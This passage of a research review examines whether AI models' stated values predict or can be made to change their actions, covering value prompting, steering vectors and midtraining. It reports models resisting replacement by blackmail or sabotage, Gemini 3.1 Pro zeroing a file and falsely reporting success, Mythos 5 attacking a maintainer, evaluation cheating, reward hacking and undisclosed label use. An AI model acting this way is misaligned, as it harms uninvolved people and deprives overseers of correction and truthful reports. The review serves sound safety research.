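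In the grading task, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all four, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to different models, so an unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. Both agents also favoured labels of more capable models, which is a shortcut and does not necessarily reflect a value. Neither told the user that it had used the labels. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's.

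In most of these tasks, Betley and colleagues infer the value from the bias it is supposed to explain. They conclude from Claude's pro-Anthropic answers that it favours Anthropic. Such answers are good evidence of a bias, but they can't show that values a model has expressed elsewhere predict its behaviour.

The leisure activities task does test this. Each model first rated 100 activities from 0 to 100 according to its own preferences. In a new conversation, a group of friends asked it to pick one of two activities completely at random. With no tools, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated .82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to .53 when the model could look up the exact time as a source of randomness, and to .14 when it could toss a virtual coin. Models often looked up the time first and then decided which digits would stand for which activity. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed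 no bias when set to reason as much as possible.

The correlation of .82 shows a consistent effect, but not necessarily a large one. Each activity came up about 200 times, so chance alone would make selection rates vary by around 3.5 percentage points. Preferences that shifted the rates by only about 5 points on average could produce the same correlation. The model's preference ratings may also partly reflect what it thinks is good for people, because they were very similar to its separate ratings of how much each activity would benefit the user. The preference ratings usually explained the choices somewhat better than the benefit ratings did.

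### More attempts for favoured recipients

An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models work harder on tasks that match their stated preferences. A user asked an agent to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, such as an animal charity. The payment tool always returned an error, usually with a suggestion to try again. The researchers counted the agent's attempts in 50 runs per recipient, and separately asked each model how much it would like a donation to go to that recipient.

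Models tried more often for recipients they liked, with correlations of .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 16 recipients, so the 95% intervals are wide. Claude's runs from about .2 to .85, and the lower ends for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are around zero.

Agents may have made the extra attempts for reasons other than liking the recipient. A model might stop at the first error because it finds a recipient suspicious, even if it does not value any other cause more. GPT-5.5 refused in nearly every run in which the money would go to an American political party or campaign. The analysis excluded refusals, but milder doubts of the same kind could have shortened the remaining runs. The experiment does show that how long agents persisted depended on who would benefit, even though they were not told to act on their preferences.

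### Why some behaviour follows preferences and some does not

These results seem to conflict. Models made more attempts at a payment when they preferred the recipient, but they did not write better essays for a reward they preferred, and their reading accuracy barely changed. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this, because Kimi K2.5 shifted its estimates toward the good cause but was also one of the seven models that wrote no better for outcomes they preferred.

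One possible explanation is that a preference matters mainly when the request leaves a choice open. Suppose a model picks the response with the highest total of

H + wV

where H is how well the response meets the request, V is how much the model likes the expected outcome, and w is a small weight, here 0.1.

Giraffe estimates of 48 million and 36 million are about equally defensible, so H might be 9.1 for the first and 9.0 for the second. If the second helps the good cause, so that V is −2 for the first and +2 for the second, the totals are 8.9 and 9.2. A slight preference for the cause is then enough to change the answer from 48 million to 36 million.

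Suppose H is 9 for a good essay and 7 for a mediocre one, their chances of winning are 60% and 30%, and winning brings a reward worth 2 to the model. V is then 1.2 for the good essay and 0.6 for the mediocre one, so the totals are 9.12 and 7.06. If the reward is worth only 0.5, the totals are 9.03 and about 7.02. The model writes the good essay in both cases, because the request and the reward both favour it. The choice reverses only if the reward is terrible. At −100, the totals are 3 for the good essay and 4 for the mediocre one, so the model writes the mediocre one.

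This rule produces all three patterns: estimates shift, preferred rewards do not improve essays, and harmful outcomes make essays worse. It also fits the Bitcoin experiment, because a request to send money doesn't specify how many errors to tolerate. In the reading task, each question has one right answer, but a model can still decline to give it. Refusals varied with the entity in two of the three models that Slama and colleagues could test for this, although in one of the two, Model D, they varied in the wrong direction.

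Many of the "dispreferred" rewards were still good outcomes, which makes the explanation more plausible. In three of the four sets of outcomes in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the lowest-ranked outcomes were mainly saving one person or animal, and the highest-ranked were mainly saving many. A model that cares about lives has a reason to write well for either. The policies are harder to explain this way, because a model might want to prevent some of the lowest-ranked ones, such as wider use of the death penalty. Yet larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to better writing there either. The explanation can be right only if the models objected less strongly to these policies than to the harmful causes.

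The plea for effort did improve the writing, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. Perhaps models write longer and more elaborate text after the plea because it changes what the user appears to want, while a reward doesn't indicate what kind of text the user wants. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a rough draft is acceptable, which leaves the amount of effort open, and then varying the reward. They could also return to the agentic tasks and measure how long each model kept trying before it failed, since success rates wouldn't show a difference in persistence.

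In exploratory tests, Betley and colleagues found no signs that current models deliberately do badly on evaluations of dangerous capabilities because of their values. This agrees with the other two studies, in which ordinary preferences had little effect on how well models did a well-defined task.

If the explanation is right, a purchasing agent that prefers clean suppliers would favour them when two bids are close, when the client's instructions are vague, or when it has to estimate a delivery date that nobody can check. It would not negotiate any better for a client it likes, so an auditor who looked only at the quality of its work would miss the preference.

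### When the same model acts as an agent

These experiments test narrow preferences on a handful of tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests broad values across 4,335 agentic tasks in 394 simulated settings. Each task puts two values in conflict, and the values come from 28 psychological questionnaires and theories. The instructions never mention the conflict, so the agent's priorities show only in what it looks at and does.

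Before testing, the researchers prepared two example solutions for each task, one for each value, and psychologists checked them. A second language model then scored the agent's actions against a list of behaviours that express each value. This measures behaviour better than asking a model to choose between two described actions, though the scores depend on how the second model interprets the agent's actions. For example, a purchasing agent that rereads a contract might be showing conscientiousness, a concern for security or confusion.

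Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as agentic tasks, and report that the models' value profiles differed markedly between the two formats. They support this with a theorem that the two profiles always match if and only if both formats always produce the same outcomes, but only the comparison is evidence that the profiles differ.

The agents' priorities differ from questionnaire answers in at least one way: they put less weight on benevolence. On the ten values of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, 14 models acting as agents scored highest on security, self-direction and universalism, and benevolence was among the bottom three. In many of the questionnaire profiles that Rozen and colleagues collected, benevolence was near the top. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and the scoring differ, but the gap would make sense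 if most office tasks give an agent more occasion to be careful than to be kind.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and passes back the results. Changing only the harness also changed the profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh out of ten in a basic harness but second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source one. The direction of change depended on the model. The Codex harness made GPT-5.4 act less closed-minded (its score fell from 5.96 to 3.29) but made Kimi K2.5 act more so (its score rose from 4.18 to 7.67).

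Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model, but their comparison exaggerates the harness's effect. They found that scores for single values often moved by more than one point between harnesses, and compared this with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models. But the differences between models are between averages over many values, in which high and low scores cancel out. Models differed far more on single values. For example, scores for respect for authority ranged from 2.09 for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.80 for Grok 4.20.

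Noise may also account for some of the movement. With 332 values and two per task, each value appears in only about 26 tasks on average. If each score had a standard error of half a point, the highest and lowest of four measurements of an unchanging value would typically differ by about one point. The largest shifts are too big for noise to explain, but it may explain many of the smaller ones.

A profile measured in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how the company's purchasing agent will act, and a profile measured in one harness may not hold in another. The company would need to test the agent in the system it plans to use.

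### Acting against a stated judgement

A more serious mismatch appeared when AISI tested models' hacking skills in July 2026. In the worst incident, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who was not involved in the test. No harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and questioned Mythos 5 about it. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. During the task, it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people involved were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

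A person who says that something would hurt others and then does it has usually weighed the harm against something else. The model may not have done so, since its answer to the direct question and its reasoning during the task rested on different beliefs about who was real. The gap between its answer and its action could then come from a convenient mistake about the facts, much like Claude's revised estimate of giraffe spots, and need not mean that the model places no value on avoiding harm. Either way, an auditor who had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would hurt anyone would have expected it not to carry it out.

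Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in the institute's hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

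## Whether changing values by prompt or by steering changes behaviour

A company that dislikes its AI purchasing agent's orders will want to change them as well as predict them. It could prompt the agent to value nature, or steer the model directly. Even if high ratings of nature correlate strongly with orders for less polluting products, neither method is guaranteed to work, because the ratings and the orders may only share a common cause.

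Let V be the importance a model gives to nature, B the share of its orders that go to clean suppliers, and U everything else that affects those orders:

B = βV + U

A researcher who compares many models and fits a line to their V and B will find a slope of

β + Cov(V, U) / Var(V)

which can be large even if β is zero. If the researcher instead raises V in a random half of the runs, U no longer rises with it, and the slope is β. This is what an intervention adds to a correlation.

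Nobody can set V directly, however. Researchers add a prompt, or a vector inside the model, which raises V by some amount p and may also change the orders by an amount d through other routes. The total change is then

βp + d

An agent told "you love nature" might order from the clean supplier because it takes the phrase as a request to do so. All of the change would then be d, and the experiment would provide no evidence about β.

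### Value injection

*From Values to Opinions* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to change a model's whole value profile, though its aim was to predict what groups of people think without surveying them on every issue. A group's scores on ten values are easy to collect, so the researchers trained a model to reproduce those scores and then used it to predict the group's opinions.

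They used value questionnaires to sort 54,763 people in 28 European countries into 100 clusters with similar values. They then added the 28 national averages and trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each of the 128 profiles. Their method, value injection, uses two training tasks, both built from arguments labelled with the values they appeal to.

In argument generation, the model learns to put "I would say" before arguments that suit the profile and "I would not say" before the rest. An argument suits the profile only if the group scores at least 3 out of 6 on every value the argument appeals to. For example, if an argument for a carbon tax appeals to universalism and security, it gets "I would not say" for a group that scores 2.7 on universalism, even if that group scores high on security. In question answering, the model reads an argument and rates how much the value behind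 it is "like me", on the same six-point scale as the value questionnaire.

The table gives the average squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| | Value questionnaire | Opinions | Described behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both training tasks | .034 | .099 | .071 |
| Question answering only | .053 | .099 | .075 |
| Argument generation only | .182 | .174 | .137 |
| Llama with the profile in its prompt | .189 | .137 | .073 |
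| ChatGPT with the profile in its prompt | .146 | .169 | .127 |

The low error on the value questionnaire is unsurprising, because question answering prepares a model for it. The opinion results are more interesting, because Kang and colleagues compared the models with the groups' real answers to 123 survey questions on subjects such as politics, trust and well-being. The square root of the error, which gives the size of a typical miss, was about 31% of the scale for the trained models and 37% for the prompted Llama.

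This is a real improvement, but the group's values may not have caused it. Training on six-point answers could make a model respond to surveys more like a person, whichever profile it learns. The right control would have been a model trained on another group's values, but the comparison included only prompted models.

In the behaviour test, the models read 500 everyday scenarios and said whether they would do the same. Training worked only slightly better than prompting. The scoring relied on the assumption that the higher a group scores on a value, the more often its members act on it, rather than on records of what people had done. The test therefore measured whether the model's answers were consistent with the value profile.

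In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on survey answers that changed the target values and left the others nearly unchanged. This also shifted the models' behaviour on other tasks, but how far depended heavily on the model, the value and how the training data described the value. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), stating the value explicitly in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised a score for how well a model's replies expressed it from .57 to .83.

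### Moral views and political answers

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested whether prompting a model with a moral view changes its political opinions. They showed 12 models a completed moral questionnaire whose answers all endorsed, or all rejected, one moral view. The models then took the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to +10. Positive scores are right-wing on the economic axis and authoritarian on the social axis.

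The researchers also varied the model's role. It answered as if the moral profile were its own, predicted the answers of a person with that profile, or acted as a political strategist choosing answers that would appeal to such a voter. For each view, the table lists the average economic shift and then the average social shift between endorsing and rejecting it.

| Moral view | Own profile | Another person's | A voter's |
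|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (the greatest overall benefit) | +2.35, +1.95 | +2.81, +2.82 | +3.50, +4.60 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | −1.49, −0.68 | −1.08, −1.46 | −1.47, −1.65 |
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | −5.86, −4.94 | −7.39, −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52, −3.89 | −6.43, −4.82 | −8.44, −5.57 |
| Loyalty | +1.81, +5.36 | +1.80, +6.64 | +1.91, +8.34 |
| Authority | +2.90, +6.80 | +2.84, +7.53 | +3.64, +9.28 |
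| Purity | +0.61, +4.83 | +0.03, +5.31 | +1.15, +7.09 |

Some of these shifts cover a third of an axis or more, but they compare a model told to endorse a value with one told to reject it, rather than with a model in an ordinary conversation. Telling a model to reject care or fairness gives it a very unusual character, which may account for much of the difference.

The directions of the models' shifts are plausible because people show the same pattern. When Yuan and colleagues gave the same tests to 100 people, those who leaned utilitarian were 0.77 points further right economically and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who did not. The models' economic shift was three times as large, perhaps because the prompt gives the model one moral view and little else to go on, while people hold theirs alongside many other commitments.

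The most informative result is how the shifts varied with the role. Social shifts were larger for every moral view when the profile belonged to someone else, and nearly all the shifts were largest for the strategist, who doesn't need to share the voter's morals. The models evidently know which political opinions tend to accompany which moral views. They could also use that knowledge in the first-person version, to work out what a person with those questionnaire answers would say. The results therefore show that moral information in a prompt changes political answers, but not that the model has adopted the moral view.

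### Inducing one value at a time

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, asked whether prompting a model with a value also makes it behave in line with that value. They wrote one prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then defines power. They put over five million questions to seven models.

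To imitate a human population, they mixed the answers from the ten prompts. In the best mixture, the model with no value prompt represented the roughly half of people who have no single dominant value. The arrangement of values in these simulated populations scored about .8 for similarity to the human circle, where 1 is a perfect match.

They then correlated each value with each of several behaviours and compared these correlations with those from studies of people. The agreement averaged between .46 and .68, depending on the model. It was highest for a charity game (.78) and everyday behaviours (.73), and lowest for a scale of helpfulness (.39). All of these behaviours were measured from answers in which the models reported how often they do things or how likely they would be to donate, or chose between described payoffs in the game.

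The agreement measures only the pattern of the correlations, not their size. If power, security and universalism correlated with giving at .1, .2 and .3 in people and at .3, .6 and .9 in a model, the agreement would be perfect. A model could therefore score well even if its values predicted giving far more strongly than people's values do.

Yehudai and colleagues measured values and behaviours separately, which rules out priming by the questionnaire. But the value prompt came before both measurements and could have affected each directly, so the experiment can't show that the change in values caused the change in behaviour.

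Replacing the description with a value questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in lowered the average agreement with people from .59 to .42. Agreement rose slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, from .66 to .68, but fell from .56 to .17 for Qwen3 235B. Most of the models apparently did less well when they had to infer the value from ratings than when it was named.

### Following an instruction or acting on a value

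A purchasing agent that is told "you care deeply about nature" and then picks the clean supplier may be doing what the prompt implies its client wants, rather than acting on a value. This objection applies to every experiment that induces a value by prompt. The distinction matters in practice because an instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and another instruction can override it.

Comparing a value prompt with a direct instruction would help to show whether the prompt works like a value or like an instruction. One group of runs gets no addition to the prompt, a second gets "you care deeply about nature", and a third gets "order from the supplier with the lowest emissions". The researcher then records the orders and any decisions that the instruction doesn't mention, such as choosing air freight or extra packaging. The direct instruction should change only the orders. If the value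 prompt does the same, it is working as a vaguer version of the instruction. If it also changes freight and packaging, but less as the greener options become more expensive, it is working more like a value.

Even then, the model could be interpreting an instruction broadly. Another group, given the sentence "the client cares deeply about nature", would help test this. If that sentence changes the decisions just as much, the agent only needs to know what somebody wants to change its decisions, as was the case for the models playing strategist in the political test.

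In a simpler comparison, Huang and colleagues gave models everyday dilemmas and found that they did slightly worse at playing a person who holds a value than at picking the option that fits it. Even where a model had already identified the right option, its accuracy in the role fell by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure to enact values, but a person who prizes achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, so the role allows choices that a direct instruction rules out. The study also measured answers rather than behaviour, and the two don't always change together. An earlier experiment gave models an agreeable persona, which changed how they described themselves but barely changed how often they gave in to users.

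### Prompts and the actions of agents

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test with real actions, in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*. They copied six kinds of website, including a shop and a flight search, and gave four agents 14 tasks such as buying milk or renting a car. Each prompt contained a value such as universalism or frugality, a concrete preference such as vegan food or saving money, or neither. They analysed what the agents searched for, clicked on and chose in 427 completed runs.

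Agents prompted with a preference tended to search for the thing it named, apply a filter and finish. Agents prompted with a value first worked out what it meant on that page, then compared more options. For tradition they looked for family-owned cafés, and for universalism they picked organic products. Prompting an agent with a value therefore has a different effect from telling it to perform one act.

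The influence was easy to disrupt. GPT-4o finished its value tasks in an average of 2.6 steps when the page showed discount and bestseller badges, compared with 5.86 without them, and agents sometimes took the discounted item while talking about universalism. The badges appeared in only six tasks, so differences between tasks may explain part of the drop, but the drop remained after the researchers controlled for task type. Agents also stretched the values to fit the available items, in one case by arguing that organic milk is innovative.

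The experiment doesn't answer the objection, for two reasons. Apart from saving money, which matches frugality, the preferences were not concrete versions of the values, so the results can't show whether a value and the matching instruction lead to the same purchase. The prompts also attributed the values to a user called Sarah, and the agents reasoned about what she would want. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can turn a client's values into purchases. That may be all a company needs, but an agent could do it without having any values of its own.

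A fair comparison also has to allow for how often direct instructions fail. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two Gemma 4 models to adopt the behaviour they showed least often on each of 23 aspects of their working style. In the larger model, the average frequency of these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. An instruction to use decorative symbols raised their use from 16.5% to 98.4%, while one to cite sources throughout the answer raised that behaviour only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A value prompt that raised clean orders by 20 percentage points would therefore do about as well as the average direct instruction did in the larger model. If a value prompt had no effect, the reason might be that the behaviour is hard to change with any prompt.

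Dong and colleagues found that where the text is placed also matters. They gave three agents a target ranking of five moral values, chosen to be as far as possible from each agent's usual ranking, and inferred the new ranking from the agents' actions. When the target was in an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up at the intended rank, while a random order would average one. When it was in a skill, a component that the agent software loads, the average was 3.7.

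The second figure is somewhat inflated because it uses each agent's best result from three harnesses. Still, GPT-5.4 reproduced the entire target order with a skill in one harness and placed no value correctly with the prompt. The prompt's weak effect fits the finding that putting models' own rankings in their system prompts made many of them less consistent. But a skill also tells an agent what to do, so the instruction-following objection applies equally to its success.

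### Adding a value inside the model

In steering, researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with expressing a value, and add it to the activations while the model runs. The prompt doesn't have to state the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for Schwartz's ten values, mainly in three small open models.

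They began with 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. The models answered them once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed that value. For each reply, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer of the network, which gives a long list of numbers. The value vector is

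v = average over replies that express the value − average over replies that don't

and steering replaces each activation a with

a + αv

where α sets the strength. With only two numbers per activation, averages of (2.0, 1.0) and (1.5, 1.2) would give v = (0.5, −0.2). At a strength of 4, an activation of (1.0, 1.0) would become (3.0, 0.2).

This produced two vectors for each value, one from replies where nobody had asked for the value and one from replies where the system prompt included a request for it. Their directions were partly similar. To see what each contributed by itself, Han, Lim and colleagues also removed from each vector the part along the other. The table gives the average rise in expression of the target value in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in English.

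| Vector added | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Written answers, scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unasked, without the overlap | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.31 | +0.52 |

The questionnaire figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer. The vectors worked in four other languages, so they capture more than English vocabulary. The directions shared by the two vectors roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle. Prompted and unprompted values therefore have something in common inside these models, which counts against the idea that value prompts work only because the model follows instructions.

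However, the rest of the prompted vector supports that idea. When Han, Lim and colleagues subtracted the unasked vector from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, so most of what the prompt added was not specific to any one value. They then added the average difference to models that were given harmful requests and system prompts encouraging them to comply. On one set of requests, the attack's success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen. The same direction also helped with following an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, which has nothing to do with values.

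This is direct evidence that value prompts also activate a general tendency to comply, although the method made that tendency likely to appear. Every reply in the prompted condition followed an instruction to express the value, so sorting replies by whether they expressed it also sorted them by whether the model had complied. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary value prompt's effect depends on this tendency. The amount seems to vary with the format, since the table shows that without the overlap, the prompted vector did much better than the unasked one on the questionnaire but no better in written answers.

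Steering that changes a model's answers to one questionnaire can also change its answers to another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering with vectors for moral concerns such as care changed some models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In those models, it also changed answers to the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and to a question about political ideology.

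To test actions as well as answers, Han, Lim and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a model chooses what its character does. Adding the power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and adding the benevolence vector reduced both. Nobody had told the model to seek power, so this is better evidence than a prompt can give that changing a value changes behaviour. However, the model was still choosing actions in a story, and the vector may do more than change a value, for example by making words about power and status more likely.

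### A direction that predicts without steering

Finding a value inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tested this with dispositions instead of values: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out a lot or a little of each disposition, and trained a linear probe to identify the kind of prompt from a Qwen 3.5 model's activations. Yap then derived a steering vector from the probe's weights.

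The experiment measured the model's actions in 1,800 runs, in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Steering with the autonomy vector at moderate strength reduced the share of tool calls that were questions to the user from 78% without steering to 5%, and raised the average number of other tool calls per run from 0.30 to 2.10.

The probes for risk and tool use were almost equally accurate at the same layer (R² of .795 and .792). The tool-use vector made the model search more. The risk vector mostly made it stop asking questions without doing anything else instead, and Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait but has no causal role in the behaviour.

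The conclusion is reasonable as a warning but less secure as a finding. The probe predicted which kind of prompt the model was reading, not the model's behaviour, and it could have done so by detecting cautious or daring wording. The two vectors also differ less sharply at equal strength, where they raised tool use by 0.62 and 0.26 standard deviations, each plus or minus about 0.4. The general point still holds, and it applies equally to the probes Mazeika and colleagues used to predict utilities.

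Every steering vector made the model less likely to consult the user, and none had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to change. Even the deference vector made the model less deferential. Yap had expected to find five separate traits, but interprets the results as a single dimension running from asking the user first to acting independently.

The scoring explains part of the collapse. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it did, so the two scores were opposites by definition. A run in which the model used no tools also counted as autonomous, so any vector strong enough to disrupt the model could appear to make it more autonomous. The vectors that did make the model act more also led to different kinds of action. About half the tool calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% of those under the tool-use vector were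 web searches.

The same mistake would be easy to make with values. If a nature vector reduced an agent's orders from polluting suppliers, the company would have to check that the agent was still placing orders.

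## Whether training a model on values changes what it does

A system prompt affects a model only while it is in the conversation, and a steering vector only while someone applies it. Developers want values that last longer and that guide a model in situations nobody foresaw, so they write the values down and train models on them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that describes the character Anthropic wants them to have and explains why. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, relies more on explicit rules.

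The standard way to teach such a document is to fine-tune the model on conversations in which it behaves as the document requires. But the same examples can fit more than one value. Suppose a company fine-tunes its purchasing agent on a thousand orders from low-pollution suppliers, all of which happen to be local. The agent may learn to protect nature or to buy local, because the orders are consistent with both. Developers hope to steer the model towards the intended values by midtraining it on documents about them before fine-tuning.

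### Same cheeses, different opinions

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried this on a toy problem. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They generated varied documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set, before the model had learned to act as an assistant. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences.

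The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents but no cheese conversations showed these preferences less.

The documents therefore changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. This goes further than value injection, which trained models to give the answers that a value profile implies, because the fine-tuning here had nothing to do with art or politics. But the experiment measured only preferences and opinions, such as a liking for cheap art, and did not test whether the model would give something up for a value.

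### An agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues ran a harder test using the agentic misalignment scenarios that Anthropic reported in 2025. The model handles a company's email, which includes messages indicating that the model may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. In a well-known version, the model is instructed to serve American interests, and the emails show that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or accept its replacement.

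Li and colleagues wrote a spec on how to think about such situations. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained two models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations consistent with it. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
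| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The effect of training on simple conversations carried over to an agent with tools, a long context and something to lose. But the spec dealt with self-preservation, which is exactly what the scenarios test, so the result doesn't show that teaching good values in general would have the same effect. The documents weren't always necessary. Qwen 3 took almost no harmful actions without them when it was trained on enough conversations with written reasoning.

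A further comparison used three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a safety rule as permission to do harm. In Qwen 2.5, the rate of such reinterpretations was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

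### Which training data carried over at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove the same behaviour from its own models. The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that turned down the harmful option. This helped surprisingly little. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

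| Training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmless responses | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, harmless responses with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Responses in both the second and third rows end with the model refusing to do harm. To get the reasoning, the researchers generated the responses with a system prompt instructing the model to be open and respect rules, then removed the prompt before training. The advice data resembles the tests less, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios with reasoning.

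The advice had to be written carefully. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Training on the similar scenarios also didn't improve the model's results on a broader automated audit, where the advice-trained model did best. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate could have mistaken a narrow fix for a broader change in the model's character.

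In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, few if any of them about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

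Newer scenarios reveal much that the older tests miss. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI company whose researchers wanted to remove part of a model's capacity for introspection, over the agent's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11. In one run it replaced a file with zeros and reported success.

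Claude Opus 4.5, which never did harm in the older tests, interfered in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, but both told the team. The constitution prohibits both sabotaging assigned tasks and "attempting to deceive or manipulate" the people in charge, and the models followed only the second rule. The constitution may not explain their openness, because models from OpenAI and DeepSeek behaved the same way. The rates also can't be used to rank models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make particular models misbehave, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

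### Where the effect faded

Other attempts went worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first copy was trained on 340 million tokens of articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. The second was trained on the same kinds of text about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but received no safety training.

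On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On a varied set of chat tests, the copies with good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. On agentic tests, all three averaged about the same. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, which would help it learn better conduct in later training. If so, the models learned about misbehaviour as a topic, and the values in the documents made little difference.

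In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a sharper split between what a model endorses and what it does. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A known remedy is to state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case, so that the model doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat.

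Jose and Stastny tried to build that message into Llama 3.3 70B beforehand, by training it on 200 million tokens of documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted the view, defending reward hacking in debates and approving of its own hacks. But when the researchers then rewarded it for hacking, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the four training runs with the documents ended between .37 and .55, against .25 to .36 for the five runs without them. The prompt, unlike the documents, did prevent the problem.

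Even harmless later training can undo the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on questions and answers expressing similar concern. The copy trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, and the other scored 40%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both copies scored 52%. The original gap may partly reflect the amount of training data, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

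### How two percent of the examples reversed a choice

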